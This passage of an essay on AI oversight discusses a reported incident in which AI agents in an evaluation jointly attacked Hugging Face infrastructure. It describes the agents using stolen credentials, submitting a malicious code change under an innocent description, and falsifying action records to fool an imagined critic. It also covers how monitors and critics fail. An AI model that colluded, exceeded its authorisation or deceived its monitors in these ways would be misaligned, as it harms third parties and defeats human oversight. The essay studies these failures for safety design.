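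Many agents also recorded that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. The investigators found one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. These systems knew enough to refuse, but very few did, and even a firm refusal removed only one participant. To stop the attack, an agent would have needed a way to warn a person who could intervene.

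The agents developed some checks of their own. They asked others to hold off while they worked on something, and they could veto a proposal. When one agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset, it asked the group for permission first, and the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds. Checking with the group was useless in another case, where an agent announced a risky step and went ahead when nobody had objected within about 40 seconds.

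Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, so the stoppage is not evidence that anybody was in control. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Critics and monitors

Drexler combines isolation with other safeguards. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI systems will find it hard to collude if people give them opposed roles, train them differently and restrict their communication. A critic assigned to find faults in a plan has no reason to protect the system that wrote it. People can then trust the overall structure without needing any particular component to be reliable.

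Monitors, like parallel attempts at a task, are less likely to fail in the same cases if they are trained differently. Four monitors that each miss one dangerous plan in ten would together miss about one in 10,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten if they were copies that failed in the same cases.

OpenAI's evaluation had almost none of what Drexler asks for. Each agent was trying to pass a test, and none had the job of criticizing the others. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The models also ran "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident therefore does not refute Drexler's design, which nobody had built.

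The incident does count against relying on restricted communication, because OpenAI believed it had restricted the models' communication. It also suggests that the models' training has to differ considerably, since two models from one company may share too many habits to monitor each other. The remaining 5% or so of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, and they joined the others readily.

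The agents had also read a paper about the evaluation and concluded that a critic model would check the records of their actions for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a critic. The agents could have passed within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out, but they spent days trying to deceive the critic they imagined, and some learned to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small tests of this trick. Giving a system and its critic opposed roles may therefore discourage the system from joining forces with the critic, but also give it a strong reason to defeat the critic.

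A real monitor might have worked well, though, because the agents discussed their cheating in their chains of thought and made little effort to disguise it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The METR investigators did not assess that claim, but they thought OpenAI's usual cyberattack filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought more widely, and CyberScoop reports that staff will receive alerts within 30 minutes.

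Farquhar and colleagues warn that if a company notices bad behaviour through a monitor and then trains the system until the monitor stops flagging it, the system may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their loan experiment is less direct evidence for this than it seems. In one run they accidentally rewarded the system for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information, so the intended penalty for mentioning it cannot have been the whole cause. They think the system was reluctant to mention nationality before their training.

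The METR investigation shows another weakness of monitors. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. One report missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it.

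The investigators say they saw no sign that the copies had lied to them but could not rule it out. They chose this model because it was available and could do the work, and they could not have covered the material in the time they had without it. Other projects will face the same choice if they produce more than people can read, and the easiest model to use as a monitor will often be closely related to the model that did the work.

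### Who would do the integrating

Drexler's arrangement leaves the choice of plans to people. On the message board, agents took over that role as well. No one had appointed the agent that inherited the first agent's notes, but it did some of the same work as Groves and Oppenheimer. It divided the problem into several lines of research and handed out hundreds of assignments. The investigators estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

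Companies are also deliberately giving AI systems more of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It said that people still supervised the work and that its own models had made the ratings. Models may overrate other models' contributions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It is also hard to reconcile with the two unpublished papers on which agents made no substantial progress, although leading work is easier with experienced colleagues close at hand. Even if the true share is much smaller, Anthropic now counts leading research as part of what its AI systems do.

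Using an AI as the integrator would undo much of the case for bounded tasks. An integrator needs broad knowledge and authority, and it has to stay with the project long enough to see problems develop. These same features make a single powerful agent worrying. Keeping the worker AIs narrow gives little protection against the system that assigns their work.

People could also divide the integrator's job by having it propose one decision at a time and wait for approval. This resembles MONA, and the same rule about the size of a step applies. George Low could judge a change to the Apollo spacecraft because engineers, astronauts and doctors who understood it were in the room and could disagree with one another. If AI systems had designed all the parts and written the assessments, a person in his position would still have the authority to reject a change, but might have no independent reason to.

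Truman was in roughly that position when Stimson and Groves briefed him on the bomb in April 1945.
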